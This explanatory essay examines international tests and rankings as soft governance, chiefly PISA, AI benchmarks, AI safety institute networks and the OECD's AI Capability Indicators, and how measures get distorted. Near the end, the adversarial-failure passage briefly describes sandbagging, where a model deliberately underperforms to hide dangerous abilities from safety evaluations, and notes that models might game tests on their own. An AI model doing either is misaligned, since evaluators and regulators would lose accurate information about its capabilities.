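# International AI evaluations as soft governance and their distorting effects

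## How international tests and rankings govern without law

Soft governance is the use of comparison, publicity and shared standards, rather than binding law or fines, to influence conduct. A body that practises it measures countries, companies or products on a common scale and publishes the results, often in rank order. The pressure to change comes from voters, journalists, investors and rivals.

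The best-known case is in education, where the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, has tested 15-year-olds around the world every few years since 2000. The OECD cannot make any government change a curriculum, yet governments have rewritten school policy in response to the scores. Similar comparisons now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and companies rank AI models on shared tests, government institutes examine models for dangerous abilities, and several organisations rank countries on how ready they are for AI.

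### The school test

A Governing Board steers the OECD's test, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), and participating countries appoint their own project managers and comment on drafts of the results, according to the OECD's report on the latest round. A contractor, the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), designs and delivers the test, as described in ACER's *PISA 2025*. So the governments whose schools PISA compares also help shape the comparison, which matters when people ask who sets the standard.

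PISA tests a sample of pupils in each country, a method that the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, likened to an opinion poll in *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The organisers first draw a sample of schools and then a sample of pupils within them. In an earlier round, according to the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), countries sent lists of the eligible pupils at each school to the OECD's contractor for the second draw, so a ministry could not choose its best pupils. Australia's sample in the latest round was 14,658 pupils from 766 schools.

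Turning answers into scores takes a statistical model, since pupils do not all see the same questions. The OECD uses item-response theory, which links three things: how proficient the pupil is, how difficult the question is, and how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. In a common version of the model, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the pupil's proficiency, b the question's difficulty and a its power to discriminate. A pupil whose proficiency equals the difficulty has even odds. The model leaves the unit of measurement open, so the OECD chose one the first time each subject was the main focus: reading in 2000, mathematics in 2003, science in 2006. It set the average proficiency across OECD countries at 500 and one standard deviation at 100 points. In symbols, a score is 500 + 100 × (θ − μ)/σ, with the mean μ and standard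 deviation σ from that first round.

Later rounds use the same scale, so 500 is a historical reference point and the current average can differ from it. In 2025 the OECD averages were 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading. In *PISA 2025*, Andreas Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education and skills, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning, though he warns that changes in scores are always complex to interpret.

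PISA ran every three years from 2000 to 2025, with one delay during the pandemic, and has now moved to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive, an American education news site. Every round tests reading, mathematics and science and focuses on one of them. The 2025 round focused on science and was the largest so far, with more than 760,000 pupils representing about 33 million 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. The OECD's *What is PISA* explains that the round also tested computational problem solving for the first time and included an optional English test, which 22 countries and economies took. Each added test gives governments another measure on which they may rank behind other countries.

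The PISA results published on 8 September 2026 showed the lowest average reading and mathematics scores across the OECD in the test's history (OECD, 2026). By the next day, Euronews had published *Calls for action in Europe as PISA results show fall* (2026).

PISA is an example of soft governance, and Schleicher describes its influence with some satisfaction. Pupils do not revise for the test or get a grade from it, yet ministers study the results and newspapers put them on the front page. High-scoring countries become "global reference points" whose methods others study, while poor results often set off a national debate and large changes in policy. Schleicher is describing the influence of his own programme, however, and how much of that policy change the scores cause is disputed.

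Test results come with policy advice. Schleicher writes that the findings "do not prescribe specific solutions", but on launch day Cormann set out six priorities for turning the results around, including a narrower curriculum taught in more depth, ongoing training for teachers, and extra funding for the schools facing the greatest barriers. A government may ignore these recommendations, but they arrive when a minister with bad results most needs a plan, and they come from the organisation that has just published those results.

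A score gives that minister only limited evidence about policy. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* cautions that PISA captures everything a pupil has learned up to the age of 15, and that no single policy or moment accounts for it. A minister two years into the job therefore takes the credit or the blame for learning that mostly happened under earlier ministers.

Ranks need to be read even more carefully than scores. In science, ninth-placed Canada scored one point more than eleventh-placed Australia, a difference of about two weeks of school by Schleicher's conversion. Australia's rank also depends on which participants are counted. The OECD reports that it fell one place, to eleventh, while ACER reports that it stayed tenth, because ACER counts only the countries that took part in both 2022 and 2025, which excludes the group of Chinese cities and provinces at the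 top of the list. Malaysia's science score rose by 3 points, but its rank fell by ten places. A newspaper that prints only the ranks will report a decline, and a minister may be held responsible for it.

### Comparing models and countries

The most familiar comparisons in AI are benchmarks and leaderboards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Anyone with access to a model can usually run a benchmark on it, including the company that built it and wants it to do well. PISA has no real equivalent, since an outside contractor runs the test.

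Government institutes do a different kind of testing, called safety evaluation, which checks whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or has working safeguards. Public bodies that carry out or support these evaluations met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which introduced itself in its mission statement as a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

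In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", which is a politically significant change.

The Network tries to get its members, and the outside firms that test AI systems, to measure in the same way, but it publishes no league table. In February 2026 it released a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST, the US standards agency, presented in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's first full guidance followed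 at a meeting in Seoul that summer. One of the subjects is elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get a model to show the most it can do. If two institutes put different amounts of effort into elicitation, they can get different results from the same model, and comparing their findings then means little. This is soft governance through shared standards, and it attracts hardly any of the publicity that PISA does.

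Country AI indices are closest to PISA in form. They use composite scores to rank or grade countries on AI capacity, readiness or governance. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries on the strength of their AI research, industry and policy. The Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks governments on their readiness to use AI. *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) measures national AI capabilities and tracks how far governments have implemented the OECD's AI recommendation.

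### The OECD's "PISA for AI"

The OECD itself has linked its school tests to its AI tests. On 3 June 2025 its AI and the Future of Skills team released a trial version of a set of scales called the AI Capability Indicators. In a blog post about the release, *From PISA to AI*, the team cited 25 years of testing pupils and said it wanted to lay the groundwork for a systematic battery of AI assessments, "a PISA for AI". The post carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are its authors' own, but the formal report, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), also bases the OECD's claim to a leading role in AI assessment on its experience with international skills tests.

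The team complained that hardly anyone outside the field can tell what results on existing benchmarks mean. For example, OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but the team said no one really knows whether that means AI is ready for use throughout the economy. The team measured AI against human abilities instead, partly because policymakers understand them and partly because they stay fairly fixed while AI changes.

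Each of the nine abilities, from language to the manipulation of objects, has a five-level scale. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. A draft scale for consciousness appears in the accompanying OECD technical report but not in the trial release.

To assign a level, the experts first describe the steps by which AI might match a human ability, in order of difficulty for machines. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information with Google Search. Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts then gather evidence from benchmark results where they exist, from competitions, and from studies of individual systems. Where there is no good test, as with social interaction and creativity, they use their own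 judgement, which the OECD openly acknowledges. Finally, they look for the highest level at which the best available AI performs reliably.

The OECD does not make clear how much of a level AI must master to be rated at that level. In its overview of the ratings, it asks for "most aspects" of the capability, performed consistently and reliably, but in its chapter on method it says that AI at a given level can simulate all of them. The language rating follows the looser rule. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, made up facts, struggled with extended reasoning and could not learn as they went along, but the experts rated them at level 3 because they met most of the other requirements.

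| Ability | Level, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems for tasks such as logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models; early AI agents |
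| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Each of the nine ratings reflects the state of the art in one ability, across all types of system, and no single system earned all nine. The creativity rating was based on AlphaZero, while language models alone were at level 2. The blog post rated language models at level 1 in problem solving, below old-fashioned rule-based programs.

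Unlike PISA, the OECD's nine AI scales have no common exam. They also do not share a unit, whereas PISA scores can be compared from one round to the next. The OECD gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. The problem disappears only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, yet the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The OECD also does not rank companies or countries on these scales. A programme of tests is a long-term goal, with a first workshop due in 2026 and development work in 2027.

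The OECD already wants its indicators to serve governments, researchers and industry as "a global reference point", and it suggests that level 5 on every scale could mark the arrival of human-level general intelligence. If its definition of that milestone caught on, the OECD would have considerable influence over how governments respond when AI reaches it, again without any law.

The ratings are now out of date, however, because they describe AI as of November 2024. The newest reasoning model the experts considered was an early version of o1. The team left o3, DeepSeek's R1 and the AI agents of 2025 to the next edition, which it planned for early 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still listed keeping the indicators current as one of the team's two priorities for the year. No new edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. The newest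 item on the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, is a working paper from May that applies the scales to occupations.

That paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, finds "current AI capabilities" closest to the needs of routine administrative work and furthest from jobs that call for judgement in context. If it used the published ratings, its data on "current" capabilities were eighteen months old. School systems change slowly enough for a test every four years to be useful, but AI changes faster. The team's 2025 conclusion that AI was still well behind humans on every scale now describes an earlier generation of systems and is a poor basis for planning schools or jobs.

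### Who is steered, and what is in dispute

Tests and rankings influence both governments and AI companies. PISA and the country AI indices grade governments directly, while the Capability Indicators are meant to shape what governments expect of AI and how they prepare for it. AI companies are under pressure to do well on benchmarks, leaderboards and safety evaluations because customers, investors and regulators may read the results. Companies can respond much faster than governments. A ministry that wants better PISA scores has to work through thousands of schools and wait years for the next round, whereas a company can adjust a model and test it again within days. Governments also act as evaluators, since their own institutes test the companies' models.

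Reactivity is social scientists' term for any change in people's or institutions' behaviour caused by being measured. Whether such a change is welcome depends first on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The OECD's puzzlement over the o1 score was about construct validity. Teaching to the test means shifting effort to what a test covers, at the expense of what it leaves out. Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in the quality the test stands for. Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data, is a cause of score inflation specific to AI. Policy borrowing is the adoption of another country's policy, usually one that people credit with that country's high rank.

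People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what comparison does. One view, the closest to the OECD's own, is that comparison improves policy and conduct by exposing failures that governments or companies would rather not discuss and showing that others have done better. Critics who focus on incentives argue that comparison corrupts what it measures, because people under pressure to raise a number will find ways to raise it without improving the underlying quality. A more political view is that comparison serves the people who design the tests and the people who cite the results. Test-makers gain authority over what counts as success, and ministers or companies use the results to support decisions they have already made.

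Evidence can help to choose between these views, because they lead to different expectations. The hope of improvement and the fear of corruption both depend on rankings changing what governments do and evaluations changing what AI companies do. If ministers mostly cite PISA for reforms they had planned anyway, the political reading gains support. The hopeful and fearful views differ on whether higher scores mean better schooling, or better and safer AI. Copying the top scorers is a harder test for the hopeful view, since it can work only if the borrowed policy produced the high scores and still works in another country.

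Most of the long-run evidence comes from schools, and it is unclear how far it applies to companies that can retrain their models at will. If the distortions are real, it also matters whether better test design can prevent them or whether they arise whenever enough people care about a number.

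## The case that comparison improves policy and conduct

People who favour comparison argue that a ministry knows more about its schools than voters do and has little reason to advertise its failures. An AI company is in much the same position with its customers and regulators. A shared test lets outsiders see how one ministry or company compares with others on the same task. Schleicher's account of PISA applies this argument to schools, and the government institutes in the Network want common ways of testing AI for a similar reason.

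### From a common measure to a new policy

Kelley and Simmons (2015) offer the most developed theory of how comparison improves policy and conduct. In *Politics by Number*, they describe ratings and rankings of countries as social pressure that a respected body can apply without force or sanctions.

Monitoring puts pressure on countries to change their behavior, especially when it is regular. Numbers then make the results easy to use, since anyone can scan a column of figures in seconds, while the reports behind it might take weeks to read. Readers also soon treat the average as the standard that a decent country ought to meet.

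Officials are often the first to react. To supply the data, they have to search their records and assign staff to a subject they may have neglected. A bad rating in one policy area also reflects on the minister in charge, who may try to fix the problem before the next round. Voters, journalists and campaign groups can then use the rating to demand an answer, as happened in Germany after its first PISA results. Governments that expect bad publicity sometimes act before it comes.

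Foreign investors and governments also respond to ratings. Credit rating agencies have little money of their own, but a downgrade can move capital markets. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used 17 indicators compiled by other bodies to choose which countries to help. Kelley and Simmons treat domestic politics, the embarrassment of officials and pressure from abroad as separate ways a rating can change policy, so a rating can work even if the public never hears of it.

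The theory predicts that a ranking will matter only if the body behind it is credible. A competitiveness index from Switzerland carries different weight from the same index made in Russia. Pressure is also stronger when the subject is morally significant and when the rating draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, as a blacklist does. In later work on indicators such as the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, Kelley and Simmons give the most importance to repeated comparison, which keeps governments worried about their reputations.

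### A test of the theory: human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into three tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. In 2004 it added a watch list between the second and third tiers. Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to see whether the report led countries to criminalize all forms of trafficking. They estimated how much each factor multiplied the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given year.

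Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law as countries outside it. The ratio was highest for the bottom tier, at 7 to 8, and nearly 5 for the watch list. It was 1.7 to 1.9 for the second tier, which carries a mild rebuke, but 2.6 to 3.4 for the top tier, perhaps because those governments wanted to protect their reputations. A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of legislating three years later.

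These results would mean little if the State Department had criticised countries that were about to legislate anyway. Kelley and Simmons found that countries with bad ratings were on the whole more corrupt and less free, which should have made a new law less likely. Those countries were also more likely to have ratified the UN's trafficking protocol, so Kelley and Simmons controlled for ratification. The main results hold when all EU members are excluded, and when the report's first four years are excluded. Even so, they accept that their statistics cannot establish causation.

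Passing a law is also much easier than reducing trafficking, and the study did not measure whether trafficking fell. The ratings came from the US government, which since 2004 has been able to withhold aid from countries with poor ratings. It rarely did so, and the report seemed to have an effect even on countries that received no American aid. Still, few organisations that rank schools or AI models have anything like the US government's standing.

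### Joining an international test

The OECD has no such power over the countries it tests, so school tests are a better guide to what comparison can do by itself. In *The Politics of International Testing*, Kijima and Lipscy (2023) asked whether joining a cross-national test improves a country's education and, if so, how. They compiled data on all countries and all such tests, including PISA, from 1950 to 2012.

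They used net secondary enrolment, the share of secondary-age children enrolled in secondary school, as their main outcome. They could not use test scores because a country that has never taken a test has no score. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in enrolment after a country first takes part with the change over the same years in countries that have not. It removes lasting differences between countries and any shock that hits all of them in the same year. They also controlled for income per head and for how democratic each country was.

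Joining a test was associated with a rise of 6 to 7 percentage points in enrolment, which would amount to 27 to 32 million more pupils a year worldwide. The link was stronger for tests run by the OECD and by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), the other main organiser, than for smaller regional tests.

The timing of the tests helped to separate the possible causes of the rise in enrolment. A country usually signs up about two years before its pupils sit the test, and the scores come out about a year afterwards. Most of the increase had appeared by the year of the test, before voters could react to the scores, and the later gains were too small to tell apart from zero. This suggests that angry voters were not the main cause. Enrolment also rose in rich autocracies such as Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, where neither voters nor donors have much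 influence over the government. Foreign aid for education increased when countries joined, but countries that got more of it did not see higher enrolment.

Kijima and Lipscy conclude that the effect works mainly through officials and experts. Preparing for a test brings them training, conferences and contact with foreign colleagues, and it gives reformers inside a ministry an argument against their opponents. A survey of 77 officials from 46 countries supports this conclusion. In it, 84% agreed that taking part improved their country's ability to run its own assessments, while only 18% named pressure from citizens as a reason for joining and 12% expected more resources or aid. About 70% of those who could judge the effect described a direct change to policy or curriculum, and 22% saw none. However, these officials ran the tests and answered at conferences hosted by the IEA, so they may have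 overrated their influence.

A sceptical writer at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, described the theory behind tests like PISA as "nationalistic competition among elites", while admitting that this was a little uncharitable. Kijima and Lipscy's findings suggest that the description is partly right and that such competition can do some good. All the officials they surveyed said that comparing their schools with other countries' was a key reason to take part. But the timing of the gains cannot show how much came from fear of a low rank and how much from the training. If most came from the training, publishing a league table may add less than its supporters think.

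Reverse causation is the obvious worry. A government that has already decided to expand its schools might join a test to track its progress, and enrolment would then rise even if the test had no effect. Kijima and Lipscy reply that enrolment in the countries that joined showed no unusual trend beforehand. They also used their survey to identify the countries that had joined because of a new reform. The estimated effect was about twice as large in those countries as in countries that had joined for other reasons, but it was positive and statistically significant in both groups. It was also positive in countries that an international organisation had required to take part.

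This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Enrolment rose by the year of the test, which is very fast for a policy that officials supposedly picked up while preparing for it. Kijima and Lipscy point out that governments can act quickly, for instance by helping girls or poor pupils move up to secondary school. But their sorting of countries depends on officials' memories of decisions that were sometimes many years old. Reforms that were already under way probably account for some of the headline effect.

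Using enrolment as the outcome avoids the circularity of judging tests by test scores, but a ministry could fill its secondary schools by lowering the bar for entry. The reply is that this would pull down the country's scores, so an official who cared about rank would avoid it. This argument is weaker for officials who want to please international agencies, since those agencies also promote higher enrolment. Kijima and Lipscy accept that enrolment may be easier to raise than learning, and that they cannot rule out a decline in things nobody measured, such as civic education or the arts.

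Some evidence on learning comes from individual countries. *The Political Economy of Testing in Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa* credits cross-national tests with helping to both start and justify reforms in Ecuador and Peru that greatly improved learning. If a test only justified a reform, that would be equally consistent with the political reading of comparison.

### Which kinds of testing help

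*Testing* (Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2024) covers many more countries and uses PISA scores to examine which kinds of testing within a country are associated with better results. It studies national exams and school comparisons, so it does not show how PISA itself affects a country. It is relevant to the wider argument because it separates tests that let outsiders compare schools or pupils from tests that do not.

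One argument for comparison is that schooling is a problem of delegation, in which parents hand their children's education to teachers whose effort they cannot see. A test that a teacher writes for one class may help the pupils, but parents cannot use it to tell whether another school would have done better. A standardised test with published comparisons gives them that information, which gives schools a stronger reason to improve.

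The data cover more than two million pupils in 59 countries over six rounds of PISA, from 2000 to 2015. The three economists grouped 13 indicators of testing practice into four categories and estimated a model of this form:

A = controls + βT + μ(country) + μ(year) + ε

Here A is a pupil's score, T is the extent of a given kind of testing in the pupil's country that year, and ε is the error term. The controls cover the pupil's background, the school and the country. The two μ terms absorb lasting differences between countries and changes common to all countries in a given round, so the estimate of β comes only from countries that changed how much they tested.

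| Kind of testing | Low and medium performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised, with external comparison | Higher scores | No clear effect |
| Standardised, for internal comparison | Higher scores | Lower scores at the very top |
| Internal reporting, such as progress reports to parents | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Monitoring of teachers, including by inspectors | No clear effect | Lower scores |

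On average, a move from no external comparison to full use of it went with a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 25 PISA points, roughly a year of learning. The gain was much larger for countries that started low. An earlier version of the paper, Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann's *Testing* (2019), puts the effect in mathematics at

37.3 − 24.6 × (S − 400) / 100

The gain in PISA points depends on the country's average score when it first took part. A country that began at 400 would gain 37 points and one that began at 500 about 13, and the effect would disappear at around 550. The economists suggest that strong school systems already know how to help their pupils and need the information less. They also suspect that extra internal testing and teacher monitoring take teachers in those systems away from more useful work.

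Reverse causation could also distort these figures. If countries turn to testing when their schools are in decline, the method will understate the benefit. Bergbauer and colleagues ran a placebo test to see whether scores had already changed in the round before a country expanded its testing, and found no significant link for any of the four kinds of testing. Countries at the bottom have the most room to rise for other reasons, but a version of the analysis that allowed for each country's starting level gave a similar result for external comparison.

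The economists acknowledge that, with at most six observations per country, they could not definitively test the assumption that countries which expanded testing would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. When they allowed each country its own trend, the estimates became too imprecise to interpret. Governments may also have introduced other reforms along with the tests. The results held up when the economists allowed for changes in school autonomy, the reform they thought most likely to coincide, but they could not check every policy.

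A second objection is that the study uses one set of tests to judge another. Pupils who sit more standardised exams may get better at sitting them, or try harder on PISA. On effort, the economists reply that their method removes lasting differences between countries, and they cite an experiment with a short form of PISA in which grades, feedback and cash rewards had no significant effect on effort or results. They address teaching to the test in the first version of the paper, Bergbauer, Hanushek and Woessmann's *Testing* (2018). They agree that drilling pupils in the format of an exam is a waste, but argue that if the exam fairly samples what parents want children to learn, teaching its contents is how testing is supposed to work.

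That defence depends on the "if", since a country could gain in PISA's three main subjects while other subjects suffered. PISA does have the advantage of being separate from the national exams that schools prepare for, so tricks for passing those exams should only partly carry over to it. Measuring score inflation requires evidence from outside the tests.

### What the view predicts for AI

If AI companies respond as countries did, those with the worst results should improve the most, especially after first falling below a threshold that everyone understands. Companies in the middle would feel less pressure, and those at the top might work to stay there. If the lowest-rated companies instead carry on as before while the leaders merely advertise their rank, the view that comparison improves conduct is wrong about AI companies.

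The schools evidence also suggests that it matters who can compare the results. A company that tests its own models by its own methods, and reports only that they passed, is like a school that marks its own exams. Outsiders cannot tell whether a rival would have passed too. If so, such reports should have little effect, and less than tests that different evaluators can repeat on different companies' models.

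Comparable tests would also make safety promises easier to check. A promise to release only safe models is so vague that hardly any result could show that a company had broken it. If evaluators agreed on a set of dangerous tasks, how hard to push a model to perform them, and the score at which a company should hold the model back, anyone with access to the model could check whether the company had kept its promise. The shared methods the Network is working towards would supply part of this, but someone would still have to set the threshold and publish the results.

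Kijima and Lipscy's findings suggest that countries may have gained mostly from preparing for the tests. If so, AI companies might also gain from working with outside evaluators before any scores are published, by learning how to look for dangers they had missed. The Network could then do some good without publishing rankings. The comparison is limited because the officials who prepared for PISA had much to learn from the people who ran it, whereas an AI company may know more about testing its models than the institute that examines them.

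## The case that comparison corrupts what it measures

Bergbauer and colleagues defended teaching to the test, provided the exam fairly samples what parents want children to learn. Critics think that pressure to raise scores breaks this condition. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard University, points out that a test samples questions as well as pupils. Nobody can examine a 15-year-old on the whole of mathematics, so a few dozen questions stand in for the rest, as a thousand voters in an opinion poll stand in for an electorate. If a campaign learned the names of those voters and spent its budget on them, it would do well in the poll but might still lose the election. Similarly, a school that concentrates on the questions likely to come up can raise its scores without a matching improvement in its pupils' overall mathematics.

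Koretz classifies teachers' responses to this pressure by how much pupils gain from them. Longer hours, harder work and better methods raise both learning and scores, while cheating raises only scores. Other responses are harder to judge. Teachers may reallocate time towards topics that the test usually covers, or coach pupils on incidental details, such as how questions are worded. Reallocation can help if the favoured topics matter more than the ones that lose time. But scores reflect only the gains in the favoured topics, which helps to explain the score inflation that researchers have measured in American schools.

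### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on ways to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to corrupt the social processes it is supposed to monitor. Campbell counted these as two laws, one about the number becoming less reliable and the other about the work behind it getting worse, though most people now cite them as one.

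Campbell used the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves, to show how a measure can be corrupted and can also corrupt the work it measures. Officers could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted only the number. But a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions improved the rate at the expense of justice.

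Campbell's clearest example from education was an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid more for larger gains in each pupil's test scores. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the scores became the aim. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

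Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, came to his law through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. In his account, republished online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

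Goodhart's law is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation, which can fail when one becomes a target, even if nobody cheats. It does not predict that the target will damage the economy. Campbell's law is about people whose jobs or incomes depend on a number, and it predicts that their work will suffer along with the measure. If only Goodhart's law held for a school league table, high scores would stop being a sign of good teaching, but the teaching might be as good as ever.

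Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," she wrote in 1997, in a study of how the government audited British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more people expect every student to get one. Her wording is more absolute than that of Goodhart, who said only that regularities "tend" to collapse. Taken literally, her version would make every target useless, which neither his observation nor Campbell's evidence supports.

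Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. A minister who has promised a higher PISA rank has the same reason not to look closely at how the country achieved it.

AI researchers have applied these ideas to their own field. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argued that business practices and the online environment make the failures of metrics worse. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They report that companies put great effort into scoring well, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

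The EU's AI Act adds to the pressure. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks under the Act. A company might therefore prefer a low score to a high one. Eriksson and colleagues began their review with well-known critical papers and followed the citations, so they can show what critics object to but not how many benchmarks have these faults.

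### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose that a measure M equals the goal G plus some random noise. Whoever picks the highest M is then partly picking good luck. If the true quality of schools has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has one of 5, the expected true quality of a school that scores m points above average is

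m × 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8m

A school that scores 20 points above average is therefore likely to be about 16 points better than average. Officials who visit the top-ranked school will probably find a good one, though not quite as good as its score suggested. This failure is usually mild, but Manheim and Garrabrant call it the only unavoidable one, because no measure is exact.

The distortion grows when a competitor can try many times. Suppose an AI company builds ten equally good versions of a model and tests them all on a benchmark whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the company publishes only its best result, the score will be about 15 points too high. The inflation would be about 6 points with two versions and about 25 with a hundred. A rival that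 tested one equally good model once would seem to be about 15 points behind because it made fewer attempts. The inflation shrinks if the versions are so similar that they get lucky on the same questions, and it should disappear if someone retests the winner on new ones.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous differences in quality, a higher score can go with lower quality among the very top scorers. For example, if a few weak schools get hold of a leaked answer key, they may fill the top of the table. Contamination could likewise put weak AI models at the top of a benchmark they have memorised.

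Extremal failure occurs when a measure works over the usual range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, the number of words a child can read aloud in a minute is a fair guide to comprehension among ordinary readers. But a school that chose its most advanced readers by speed alone might pick some children who can pronounce almost anything and understand little of it.

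A faulty answer key can make the highest scores on an AI benchmark misleading. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. Up to that point, a higher score usually means a model knows more, but a model that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the key during training.

In causal failure, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. The simplest case is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique. Results on two tests that used to rise and fall together will then probably be less closely correlated.

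*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic judge trained on people's preferences may learn to reward length. A developer who selects the answers with the highest scores will then get longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims who knows which measure will count, like the contractors in Texarkana. Such a person may also benefit from low scores. Campbell had heard rumours that some remedial programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores down, so that pupils would seem to improve more by the end. The equivalent in AI is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program a model to do this, which could hide a dangerous ability from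 a safety evaluation.

A model might also game a test without its developer's help. The models in the *Scaling Laws* experiments were far less capable than current ones and too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose. *Scaling Laws* warned in 2022 that its results might not hold for models that could.

### Effort that moves to the test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating, but they were more interested in honest teachers. They modelled an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding one task makes the employee work harder at it and give less attention to the others.

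They illustrated this with an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

An invented example shows how large the loss can be. A school has ten units of effort to divide between tested work, a, and untested work, b, and the true value of its teaching is

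V = √a + √b

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on the same work adds less than the one before, so an even split is best.

| Effort on tested and untested work | Value of the tested part | True value of the teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the school moves all its effort to tested work, the tested part rises by 41% while the true value falls by 29%. Someone who saw only the test results would think the school had greatly improved. Smaller shifts away from an even split do much less harm. A shift to 6 and 4 units lowers the true value by about half a percent, and a shift to 8 and 2 lowers it by 5%.

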